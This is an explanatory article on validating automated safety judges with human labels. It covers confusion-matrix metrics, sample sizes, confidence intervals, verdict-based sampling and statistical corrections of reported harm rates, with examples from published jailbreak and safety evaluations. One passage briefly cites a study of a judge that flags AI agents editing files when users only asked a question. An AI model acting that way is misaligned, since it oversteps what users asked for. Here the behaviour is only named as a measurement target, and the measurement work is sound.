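# How many human labels an automated safety judge needs, and how repeated labelling changes the ground truth

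## What human labels do for an automated safety judge

An automated safety judge is a language model that labels another model's output as harmful or safe. Developers and researchers use judges because safety testing produces far more text than people can read. A benchmark of a few hundred harmful requests, put to ten models under several conditions, yields many thousands of responses. The judge labels each response, and the evaluator reports the share labelled harmful.

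That share is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts, so people label some of the same outputs by hand and compare. The number of labels is usually small: 100 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), 185 in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), and 300 in *DailySafe* (2026). *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the common procedure. Experts rate a convenience sample (items that were easy to obtain), and the developer computes how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement passes some threshold, the judge replaces the experts and the developer makes no further use of their labels. Kim adds that developers seldom justify the sample size. Whether 100 or 300 labels are enough depends on what the developer wants to use them for.

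### Prompted judges and fine-tuned judges

The most common kind of judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes the prompt for one such judge, which its experiments used on six safety benchmarks. The prompt contains the harmful request, the response, and instructions to answer "yes" if the response gives harmful or actionable help with the request and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. These instructions are the judge's whole definition of harm, and anyone can change that definition by editing the text.

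A fine-tuned judge gets its definition of harm largely from further training on labelled examples. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses two such judges. LlamaGuard-8B is a Llama model trained to sort content by a standard list of hazards, and the SORRY-Bench benchmark's judge is a small Mistral model trained on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of an unsafe prompt and a response. Some models are fine-tuned but take their definition of harm from the prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to read whatever policy the user puts there, though OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on the task it was trained for.

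Both kinds need checking against human labels. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that a grading prompt has the same weaknesses as any other prompt, including sensitivity to trivial changes of wording. Safety judges can also fail to apply a new definition of "unsafe". Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, three of them built for safety, definitions that departed from the usual ones, and the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learnt in training. A developer who writes a new policy into the prompt therefore cannot assume that the judge applies it. Checking the result with a second model is not enough, because both models can have learnt the same boundary.

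### A worked example

Suppose people have labelled all 1,000 of a model's outputs and found 50 harmful. The harm rate, or prevalence, is 5%. The judge catches 45 of the 50 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 safe ones.

| | People: harmful | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Judge: safe | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags: 45 of 50, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge passes: 912 of 950, or 0.96. (Engineers often write "true positive rate" or "recall" for the first and "true negative rate" for the second. It is worth checking which class an author counts as positive, since Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, count a correct response as the positive case, where safety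 work usually counts the harmful one.)

Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that are right. Here it is 45 of 83, or 54%, despite a specificity of 0.96, because safe outputs outnumber harmful ones by nineteen to one. Wrongly flagging 4% of the safe outputs produces 38 false flags, almost as many as the 45 correct ones.

Agreement is the share of all outputs to which the judge and people give the same label. Here it is 45 plus 912 out of 1,000, or 95.7%. A judge that answered "safe" every time would score 95%, because it would agree with people on all 950 safe outputs, but it would catch no harm at all. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small model graded 54 responses, and for most families of test item it agreed with the author's labels about as often as a constant answer would have, even though its prompt described the expected behaviour.

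Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, people label 5% of outputs harmful and the judge labels 8.3% harmful. If their labels were independent, both would label an output "harmful" 0.05 × 0.083 = 0.4% of the time and "safe" 0.95 × 0.917 = 87.1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.875. Observed agreement is 0.957, so kappa is (0.957 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875), or about 0.65. The judge that always answers "safe" has a kappa of zero.

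Kappa depends on the mix of harmful and safe examples as well as on the judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the two annotators agreed with the automated grader on 96% and 95% of examples, about the same as in the worked example, but the kappas were 0.92 and 0.90. A sample split evenly between the two classes would give those values, because chance agreement would be only about one half. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, used 140 human-labelled responses in its validation. After reweighting that sample to match how often each verdict occurred in practice, *MUSE* reported an accuracy of 0.98 but a kappa of only 0.67 for one of the two boundaries it tested. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 on a stream where harm is rare may therefore be no worse than one with a kappa of 0.90 on a balanced sample.

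A single summary figure also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false flags or mostly misses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested a grader for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user when one should not. On 299 examples, the grader caught all 131 cases that a majority of human annotators had marked, and all 24 of its errors were false flags. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a harm judge on 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it had passed. Agreement is 92% in the first case and 93% in the second, even though the first judge overcounts sycophancy and the second undercounts harm. The 89.7% agreement on safety in *DailySafe* could fit either pattern.

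Errors can also cluster in one category. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared one human rater's labels with an automated pipeline's, and the two matched on 72 of 105 responses. They matched on 67 of the 74 responses that the rater had labelled compliance, refusal or clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also found uneven agreement for judges of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The study used kappa because most verdicts were expected to be negative, and the values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the criterion and the model.

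### Building, measuring and correcting

Developers put human labels to three uses, and each use has its own name for the examples involved.

The tuning set is the human-labelled examples that a developer uses to train the judge or to write and choose its prompt. *AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide for software teams, divides it into a few training examples that may appear in the prompt and a larger development set on which the team compares versions of the judge. The development set also shapes the judge, so after many rounds of revision the judge may do well on those examples and badly on new ones, even if no development example appeared in the prompt.

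The test set consists of human-labelled examples that played no part in building the judge. Developers use it to measure sensitivity and specificity on outputs that they have not already adjusted the judge to fit. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an automated scanner for faulty tests whose separate development and test sets were unusually large. Reviewers graded 770 transcripts for development and another 742 for testing.

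The calibration set contains examples with both a human label and a judge verdict, and evaluators use it to correct a rate computed from verdicts alone. The judge in the worked example flags 83 outputs, which gives a harm rate of 8.3% when the true rate is 5%. Lee and colleagues show that the raw share from an imperfect judge tends to be too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can use them to estimate the true share from the raw one. (Their "test dataset" is the large set of outputs that only the judge has labelled, not a test set in the sense used here.) *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the size of the calibration set and whether they used the same one for several models.

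The same labels can sometimes be used for both testing and calibration, provided they had no influence on the judge. Labels from the tuning set cannot be used for either, because the judge will tend to err less often on them than on new examples.

The number of labels needed depends on whether they are used for tuning, testing or calibration. Tuning needs varied examples, because a developer learns almost nothing about borderline answers from a hundred plain refusals. Testing needs enough harmful examples. A random draw of 100 outputs from the 1,000 would contain about five harmful ones, and missing one of those five would lower the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Evaluators often deliberately pick more harmful outputs, as *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* did, but then the precision and raw agreement in the sample no longer describe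 ordinary traffic. Calibration needs more labels when the corrected rate has to be more exact or the judge is weaker.

hamel.dev's rule of thumb is 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure, with 40 to 45% of them reserved for the test set. It also advises putting at least 30 passes and 30 failures in the test set where possible. With 100 labels, the test set holds at most 45 examples, fewer than the 60 this requires. A team would need about 134 labels to meet that minimum, and many more if failures are rare and it labels examples at random.

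### The labelling loop

Descriptions of how a team builds a judge usually present the human labels as fixed and the judge as the thing that improves. In practice the work tends to go round in a loop:

1. The developer drafts a prompt for the judge and a rubric, the written criteria for what counts as harmful.
2. One or more people label a batch of outputs.
3. The judge labels the same batch, and the developer compares the two sets of labels.
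4. Where they differ, the developer revises the prompt or the rubric, or the people revise their labels.
5. The team repeats the comparison, on the same batch or a new one.
6. When agreement looks high enough, the team declares the labels final. They become the ground-truth set, the examples whose human labels everyone from then on treats as the correct answers.

An early published version comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts label a small "golden set", GPT‑4 labels it without seeing their answers, and the experts study the discrepancies and clarify the policy, repeating the process until they are satisfied with the policy. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a similar loop at the software company Honeycomb, where the judge and the company's expert passed 90% agreement after three rounds. Roughly half the set were failures,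 so the figure means more than it would in the worked example. But it is a tuning result, because the comparisons were used to revise the prompt. The loop also changed the expert, who said that reading the judge's explanations had shown him that he was inconsistent on certain edge cases.

The judge, the criteria and the labels can all change while the loop runs. Suppose a person marks an answer about how a lock works as harmful, but the judge passes it. The developer can add a sentence to the prompt so that the judge flags such answers, the team can narrow the rubric so that general explanations of locks count as safe, or the person can reconsider after seeing the verdict and change the label. Any of these resolves the disagreement, but only the first changes the judge. The criteria can also shift unintentionally, because people refine their idea of a bad output as they label more of them,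 which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. A rise in agreement from 85% to 95% is therefore hard to interpret without a record of what the team changed.

"Ground truth" here means a human decision under a policy. In Alloula and colleagues' formal definition, each text has a content category and a severity level, and the policy maps that pair to "safe" or "unsafe". The same text can get different labels under different policies, and both labels can be right. For example, a request about wine may be harmless for a general chatbot but violate the policy of a service that forbids alcohol. When labellers disagree under the same policy, a second review of the disputed example, called adjudication, determines the final label.

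Because the policy determines the correct label, a person can also get a label wrong. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked a judge that looks for AI agents changing files when the user only asked a question. The human annotator agreed with the judge on 7 of 10 cases. The annotator had dismissed some edits as too minor, but the rubric counted any creation, editing or deletion of files while answering. The researchers kept the rubric and attributed the disagreement to the annotator misreading it. They added that a threshold for minor edits would change the behaviour they were measuring and would need its own validation.

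## How many labels it takes to measure the judge's errors

Suppose for now that every human label is correct. A measured sensitivity is still uncertain, because it depends on which outputs happen to be in the test set. The judge in the worked example catches 90% of harmful outputs. On a test set with ten harmful outputs, it would catch all ten about 35% of the time and eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore report 100% and 80% for the same judge without either making a mistake.

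### A sample size for each class

Sensitivity is a proportion, and a standard formula gives the number of examples needed to estimate a proportion:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the value the evaluator expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z sets the confidence level. The usual choice is z = 1.96, which gives an interval that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

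For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 139. All 139 examples must be harmful, because safe outputs don't show how often the judge misses harm. If 5% of outputs are harmful, the evaluator has to label about 2,800 random outputs to find 139 harmful ones.

| Quantity | Margin | Examples of that class | Random outputs at a 5% harm rate |
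|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.90 | ±10 points | 35 | 700 |
| Sensitivity of 0.90 | ±5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| Sensitivity of 0.90 | ±3 points | 385 | 7,700 |
| Specificity of 0.96 | ±5 points | 60 | 64 |
| Specificity of 0.96 | ±2 points | 369 | 389 |
| Specificity of 0.96 | ±1 point | 1,476 | 1,554 |

When harm is rare, a margin of 5 points on specificity is too wide to be useful, so measuring specificity takes more labels than it first appears. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful, each point of specificity changes the number of false flags by 9.5 per 1,000 outputs. An error of 5 points would add or remove about 48 false flags, nearly as many as there are harmful outputs.

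Harm can be rarer than 5%. In *MUSE*, the judge found full compliance with only 3.1% of harmful requests when researchers sent them directly as text. Finding 139 harmful responses at that rate would take about 4,500 labels. Tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, often have the reverse problem, because most responses can be harmful and too few are safe.

An evaluator who has no idea what p will be can use 0.5, which gives the largest answer, 385 examples for a margin of 5 points. The total number of outputs hardly matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks, analysed about 20,000 jailbreak cases. To measure a judge's overall agreement on a pool of that size to within 5 points, with 99% confidence, an evaluator would need 664 labels by the formula, or about 640 after allowing for the finite pool. A sample of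 700 would therefore be enough, but whether it could also measure sensitivity would depend on how many of the 700 were harmful. If a fifth were, the sample would include 140 harmful responses, just enough for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. If 5% were, it would include 35, and the margin would be 10 points.

### Intervals for small samples

The sample-size formula is for planning. Once the labels are in, the evaluator needs an interval around the measured value. The textbook interval uses the same normal approximation as the formula, which assumes that measured proportions follow a bell curve around the true one. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue that on small, specialised ones it usually produces error bars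 that are far too narrow. Their full title gives the limit as "a few hundred datapoints". Most validations of safety judges use fewer examples than that, and each class has fewer still.

The normal approximation can fail when a judge makes few or no errors on 50 examples. If the judge gets 47 right, the approximation gives an accuracy of 94% plus or minus 6.6 points, so the interval runs past 100%. If the judge gets all 50 right, the margin shrinks to zero, even though 50 examples can't prove that the judge is perfect.

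The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It collects every true proportion that could plausibly have produced the observed count, and works out the expected scatter from that true proportion instead of from the measured one. With p as the measured proportion and n as the number of examples:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 47 right out of 50 (94%), the centre is 0.909 and the half-width is 0.071, so the interval runs from about 84% to 98%. It extends further below 94% than above it because there is more room for the true value to be lower.

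When the judge misses none of the harmful outputs in a sample, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate. If that rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful outputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n. A judge that misses nothing in 30 harmful outputs could therefore have a miss rate of about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the judge would have to catch 300 harmful outputs out of 300. At a harm rate of 5%, finding those 300 would require people to label about 6,000 random outputs.

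In a validation of this kind in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts labelled 100 conversations. They all agreed on 91, and the judge matched them on every one. By the rule of three, the judge's error rate on such clear-cut cases could still be as high as about 3%. The judge matched the majority on seven of the other nine, so its overall agreement was 98 out of 100, with a Wilson interval of 93% to 99%. The reported agreement figures do not separate misses from false flags, so they cannot be used to calculate an interval for sensitivity.

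### Labels that share a prompt

All of these formulas assume independent examples. Safety benchmarks often send the same request to several models, or wrap it in several attacks, and a judge that misreads one response to a request is more likely to misread the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and r is the correlation between the judge's errors on responses to the same prompt.

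*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, has an initial ground-truth set of 859 labelled responses. They come from 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, or about 57 responses per prompt. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would make the 859 responses worth about 130 independent ones. (The consortium also used the set to compare candidate judges and choose among them, which makes it a tuning set, not a test set.)

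*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* tests a judge on 54 responses, produced by three models answering the same 18 test items. On safety risk, the judge agreed with the label given by the author, Brett Reynolds, for 39 of the 54 responses (72.2%). Always answering "no risk" would have scored 79.6%. The judge missed all 11 responses that Reynolds labelled as risks. Because each item has three responses, those 11 could come from as few as four items. Reynolds therefore computed his intervals by resampling whole items instead of single responses. Kappa for safety risk was 0.14, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.33, and he warns that even this interval may be too narrow with only 18 items.

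A narrow interval can also mislead. Agreement on whether the model had refused was 98.1%, and kappa was 0.79, with an interval of only 0.76 to 0.79. Reynolds explains that nearly every response had the same label, so resampling hardly changed the result. There were only two refusals. The judge found both, but the Wilson interval for the share of refusals it detects still runs from 34% to 100%.

Reynolds then tried other judges, and one of them shows that overall agreement can rise even when a judge misses every case in one class. It agreed with him on 77.8% of labels for task success, compared with 66.7% for always giving the same answer, but it never used the label "partial" and so missed all 11 partial successes.

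### Sampling by the judge's verdict

When harm is rare, evaluators often use the judge's decisions to choose which outputs to label. Suppose the judge in the worked example has flagged 830 of 10,000 outputs and passed the other 9,170. A random sample of 400 outputs would contain about 20 harmful ones. If the evaluator instead labels 200 flagged outputs and 200 passed ones, the flagged outputs alone should include about 108 harmful ones.

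The raw counts from such a sample give the wrong error rates because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only 8.3% of the stream. The passed half should contain about one harmful output, since only 50 of the 9,170 passed outputs in the stream are harmful. The judge would then appear to have caught 108 of 109 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 99%, and to have passed 199 of 291 safe ones, a specificity of 68%.

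Reweighting repairs this. Each flagged label stands for 830/200, or 4.15, outputs, and each passed label stands for 9,170/200, or 45.85.

| Judge's verdict and human label | Labels | Weight | Outputs represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 108 | 4.15 | 448 |
| Flagged, safe | 92 | 4.15 | 382 |
| Passed, harmful | 1 | 45.85 | 46 |
| Passed, safe | 199 | 45.85 | 9,124 |

The reweighted sensitivity is 448 out of 494, or 91%, and the specificity is 9,124 out of 9,506, or 96%. Both are close to the true values of 90% and 96%.

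The sensitivity estimate, however, depends on a single label. In about a third of such samples, the passed half would contain no harmful outputs and the estimate would be 100%. With two harmful outputs it would be 83%, and with three, 77%. The Wilson interval for one harmful output in 200 runs from 0.09% to 2.8%, or between 8 and 255 missed outputs in the whole stream. Sensitivity could therefore be from 64% to 98%.

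Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points would require knowing the share of harm among passed outputs to within about 0.3 points. That takes roughly 2,300 passed outputs by the proportion formula, not many fewer than the 2,800 in a simple random sample. Sampling by verdict measures precision efficiently, but it saves little work in finding misses.

*MUSE* shows the effect of the weights on real data. It sampled 170 responses by the judge's verdict: 50 that the judge had called full compliance, 50 partial compliance, 40 refusals or unusable answers, and 30 that a content filter had stopped it from grading. For the 140 with a verdict, the published precision and recall on full compliance imply 21 false flags and 2 misses, which gives an unweighted accuracy of 84%. The unweighted kappa was 0.61. Reweighting raised these to the 98% and 0.67 given earlier. Precision stayed at 0.58 because every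 response with the same verdict has the same weight.

The recall of 0.94 in *MUSE* was calculated from the sample without weights. The two misses came from groups that the researchers sampled at a lower rate than full compliance, so each miss represents more responses than a correct flag does. Across all responses, the judge probably missed more than 6% of the cases of full compliance.

Evaluators can also use the judge's scores to choose which responses to label. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), an annotator labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, including extra responses that scored just above or below the judge's cut-off. The annotator and the judge agreed on 80% of this sample. The researchers then used weights to estimate how much human labels would change the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts counted as producing harmful output.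 The estimated shifts ranged from −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points across the four conditions and did not reverse the order of any main result. This check is useful for studies that compare conditions. But each combination of condition and score band had few labels, so changing a handful of them could change the estimated shifts.

Results from a targeted sample apply only to that sample unless they are weighted. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69 for its grader on 618 responses, and cautions that neither figure applies to the full data. The grader's five judgments had split on 341 of the responses, and it had abstained on another 197. The researchers drew the remaining 80 at random from the responses on which all five judgments agreed. The annotator agreed with the grader on 63 of those 80, or 79%, so the disagreement was not confined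 to the hard cases.

The rule for selecting responses to label can also hide a whole type of error. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers labelled 80 responses to prompts on which the judge had given two models different verdicts, hoping to find borderline cases. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time and considered this acceptable for a hard sample. But if the judge passed harmful responses from both models, the prompt could not enter the sample, so a type of harm that the judge consistently missed would not lower the 91%.

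### Published validations, class by class

Papers usually report one overall agreement figure, but the other published numbers are sometimes enough to recover the counts for each class. The table gives Wilson intervals for three validations, calculated from counts recovered this way.

| Validation | Harmful and safe examples | Reported agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
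| Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* | 39 and 11 | 94% | 92% (80–97%) | 100% (74–100%) |
| Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* | 49 and 51 | 96% | 96% (86–99%) | 96% (87–99%) |
| Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 195 and 75 | 86.7% | 87% (81–91%) | 87% (77–93%) |

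Wu and colleagues study attacks that pair a harmful request with a picture of a relevant scene. Three annotators labelled 50 responses from one model, and their majority label matched the judge's on 47. The annotators counted 39 attacks as successful and the judge counted 36, so all three disagreements must be successful attacks that the judge missed. A judge that called every attack successful would have agreed with the annotators on 78% of the responses.

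This validation is weakest on safe responses, because it included only 11. The judge flagged none of them, but so few examples cannot rule out a false-flag rate of about a quarter. This matters because one of the nine models the study tests has an attack success rate of only 15% on its benchmark. The researchers ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if the judge flagged any of the three responses. If errors were independent across runs, a false-flag rate of 5% per response would make 14% of cases with three safe responses count as successful attacks, which could account for nearly all of the 15%.

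Lin and colleagues had twice as many labels, split almost evenly between the classes. The judge made four errors in total. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 95.9%, consistent with two misses and two false flags. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity are therefore about equally wide, and both are too wide to predict how the judge would do on traffic where harm is rare. At a harm rate of 5%, the uncertainty in specificity alone means precision could be anywhere between 28% and 82%.

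The researchers also used the same 100 labels to choose between two judges. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 96 responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 94, and the researchers adopted GPT-4. A difference of two responses is too small to rank them. In the case most favourable to GPT-4, the judges disagreed on only two responses and GPT-4 was right on both. If two equally good judges disagreed on two responses, one of them would be right on both half the time.

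Said and Sani tested three models on harmful requests in English and Hausa, and two experts labelled 270 of the 1,440 responses. The paper reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7% for the judge. Both are shares of all 270 responses, whereas these terms normally mean the share of harmful responses that the judge misses and the share of safe responses that it flags. The paper reports 234 matches, which leaves 36 errors. The judge overlooked harm in 26 of these, or 9.6% of the 270 responses, and the other 10 make up 3.7%.

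The reported precision of 94.4% and the 10 false flags imply about 169 correct flags. The judge therefore missed 26 of about 195 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 of about 75 safe ones, or about 13% of each. The paper describes the judge as missing one violation in ten and rarely being too strict, which understates both error rates.

The corrected rates also affect the paper's conclusion that its attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. When both error rates are 13%, the judge undercounts harmful responses if they make up more than half of the total and overcounts them if they make up less than half. At the overall rate of 64.8%, the judge undercounts. But it labelled only 23% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses unsafe when the model was asked in Hausa about the future, and that figure is too high if the judge's error rates were the same there.

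### The rule of 100 to 200 labels

In the current version of *How many examples do I need for an eval?* on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend, as a rule of thumb, 30 to 50 failures in the test set where possible. For a safety judge, a failure is a harmful output. If a judge catches 27 of 30 harmful outputs, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 74% to 97%. If it catches 45 of 50, the interval narrows to 79% to 96%.

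A test set of this size is enough to reject a poor judge. If a judge catches only 15 of 30 harmful outputs, the interval for its sensitivity is 33% to 67%, and even the upper end is too low to be acceptable. The same test set is too small to distinguish a judge that misses 5% of harmful outputs from one that misses 15%, or to show whether a small change to the prompt has helped. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes about three times as many harmful examples as the upper end of the recommended range.

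The recommendation also applies to each type of failure separately. A judge that covers eight categories of harm would need 240 to 400 harmful test examples, and rare categories may not have enough distinct prompts to supply them. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 400 image-question pairs in eight categories, but only eight pairs concern pornography. Running those eight three times on nine models yields 216 responses to the same eight questions.

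## How many labels it takes to correct a reported harm rate

The judge in the worked example flags 8.3% of outputs, although only 5% are harmful. Running it on more outputs doesn't fix this overestimate, because it would still flag about 8.3% of them. An evaluator can use human labels to estimate the judge's errors and correct the figure, but a small set of labels leaves the corrected figure uncertain. When harm is rare, that uncertainty can be larger than the error the correction was meant to remove.

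### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The outputs that a judge flags are a mixture of harmful ones that it catches and safe ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

In the example this is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.083. Solving for the harm rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

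harm rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 0.083 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.043 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.86, so the corrected rate is 5%.

The denominator is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to harm. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. A J of 0.86 makes the error about a sixth larger, and a J of 0.2 makes it five times as large.

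Uncorrected rates also distort changes over time. If the model's true harm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the flagged rate would fall only from 8.3% to 4.9%, so an 80% reduction would look like a reduction of about 40%. This judge overstates harm rates below about 29% and understates those above it.

### The cost of estimating the judge's errors

The correction is exact only if the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the evaluator estimates specificity from 100 safe examples. The judge should wrongly flag about four of them, but two or six would not be unusual. The corrected harm rate is 7.2% with two false flags, 2.7% with six, and negative with nine.

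The proportion formula from the previous section gives specificity a margin of 3.8 points on 100 safe examples. The correction multiplies that margin by (1 − 0.05)/0.86, or 1.10, so uncertainty in specificity alone gives a harm rate of 5% a margin of about plus or minus 4 points. Cutting that margin to 1 point takes about 1,800 safe examples.

Error in the sensitivity estimate matters much less here. With 100 harmful examples the margin on sensitivity is 5.9 points, but the correction multiplies it by only 0.05/0.86, which reduces it to 0.3 points. So a set with many harmful examples and few safe ones is poor for correcting a low harm rate, even though it is good for measuring how often the judge misses harm.

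Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one variance formula. With F for the flagged rate, h for the corrected harm rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

variance = [F(1 − F)/N + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

N is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, m₀ is the number of safe calibration examples and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be large enough for the first term to vanish. The other two shrink only with more human labels. (The calculations below assume a very large N.)

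Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class before computing the error rates for their 95% interval, which makes the interval more reliable with small samples. They also shift its centre slightly. With 100 safe and 100 harmful calibration examples and exactly the expected number of errors, the interval for the worked example runs from 0% to 8.5%, so 200 human labels are not enough to rule out the original 8.3%. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

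A better split of the labels narrows the interval. Lee and colleagues show that when both error rates are low, the best ratio of safe to harmful examples is roughly:

m₀/m₁ = (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

For the worked example this is 11.0 × 0.63, or about seven safe examples for each harmful one. Splitting 200 labels into 175 safe and 25 harmful reduces the margin from 4.3 points to 3.3. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, the method uses a pilot of about ten examples per class to set the ratio. When harm is rare, there is little need to set the ratio, because a random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 190 safe and 10 harmful, and its margin would also be about 3.3 points.

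If people label 200 random outputs and the evaluator ignores the judge, the margin on a 5% harm rate is 3.0 points. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge's corrected estimate has a smaller variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, this happens only when the harm rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 0.95 the range widens to between 6% and 94%, and below about 0.85 it doesn't happen at any harm rate. They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

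With very few labels, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw one. In the example, the raw rate is off by 3.3 points. The corrected rate's typical error, calculated from the variance formula, is larger than that when the calibration set has fewer than about 50 random examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that epidemiologists had already found that the correction can increase total error.

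### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two kinds of data but doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge overcounts on a random labelled sample, and subtracts that from the judge's rate on everything:

harm rate = flagged rate overall − (flagged rate in the sample − human harm rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 random outputs and find 10 harmful (5%), while the judge flags 17 of the same 200 (8.5%). The judge overcounts by 3.5 points in the sample, and subtracting that from the reported 8.3% gives a corrected rate of 4.8%.

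A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

harm rate = human harm rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the worked example is 0.54. A flagged output is harmful 54% of the time and a passed one about 0.5% of the time, so each extra flag should add only about half a harmful output to the estimate. Ordinary PPI adds a whole one, which makes the estimate noisier.

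The table shows what each method achieves for the example judge with unlimited verdicts. The margins use the normal approximation, which is rough for 200 labels because only about 10 of them are "harmful".

| Method | Margin with 200 random labels | Random labels for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points | 1,820 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.3 points | 2,130 |
| PPI | ±2.8 points | 1,610 |
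| PPI++ | ±2.2 points | 980 |

This ordering of the corrections holds generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that with yes-or-no labels, no standard estimator has a smaller variance under this design than PPI++ at its best weight.

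The methods differ most in interval width when the judge is weak. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. On Chatbot Arena data, with about 40 to 50 labelled comparisons for each pair of models, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen, which at the upper end covers almost every possible answer.

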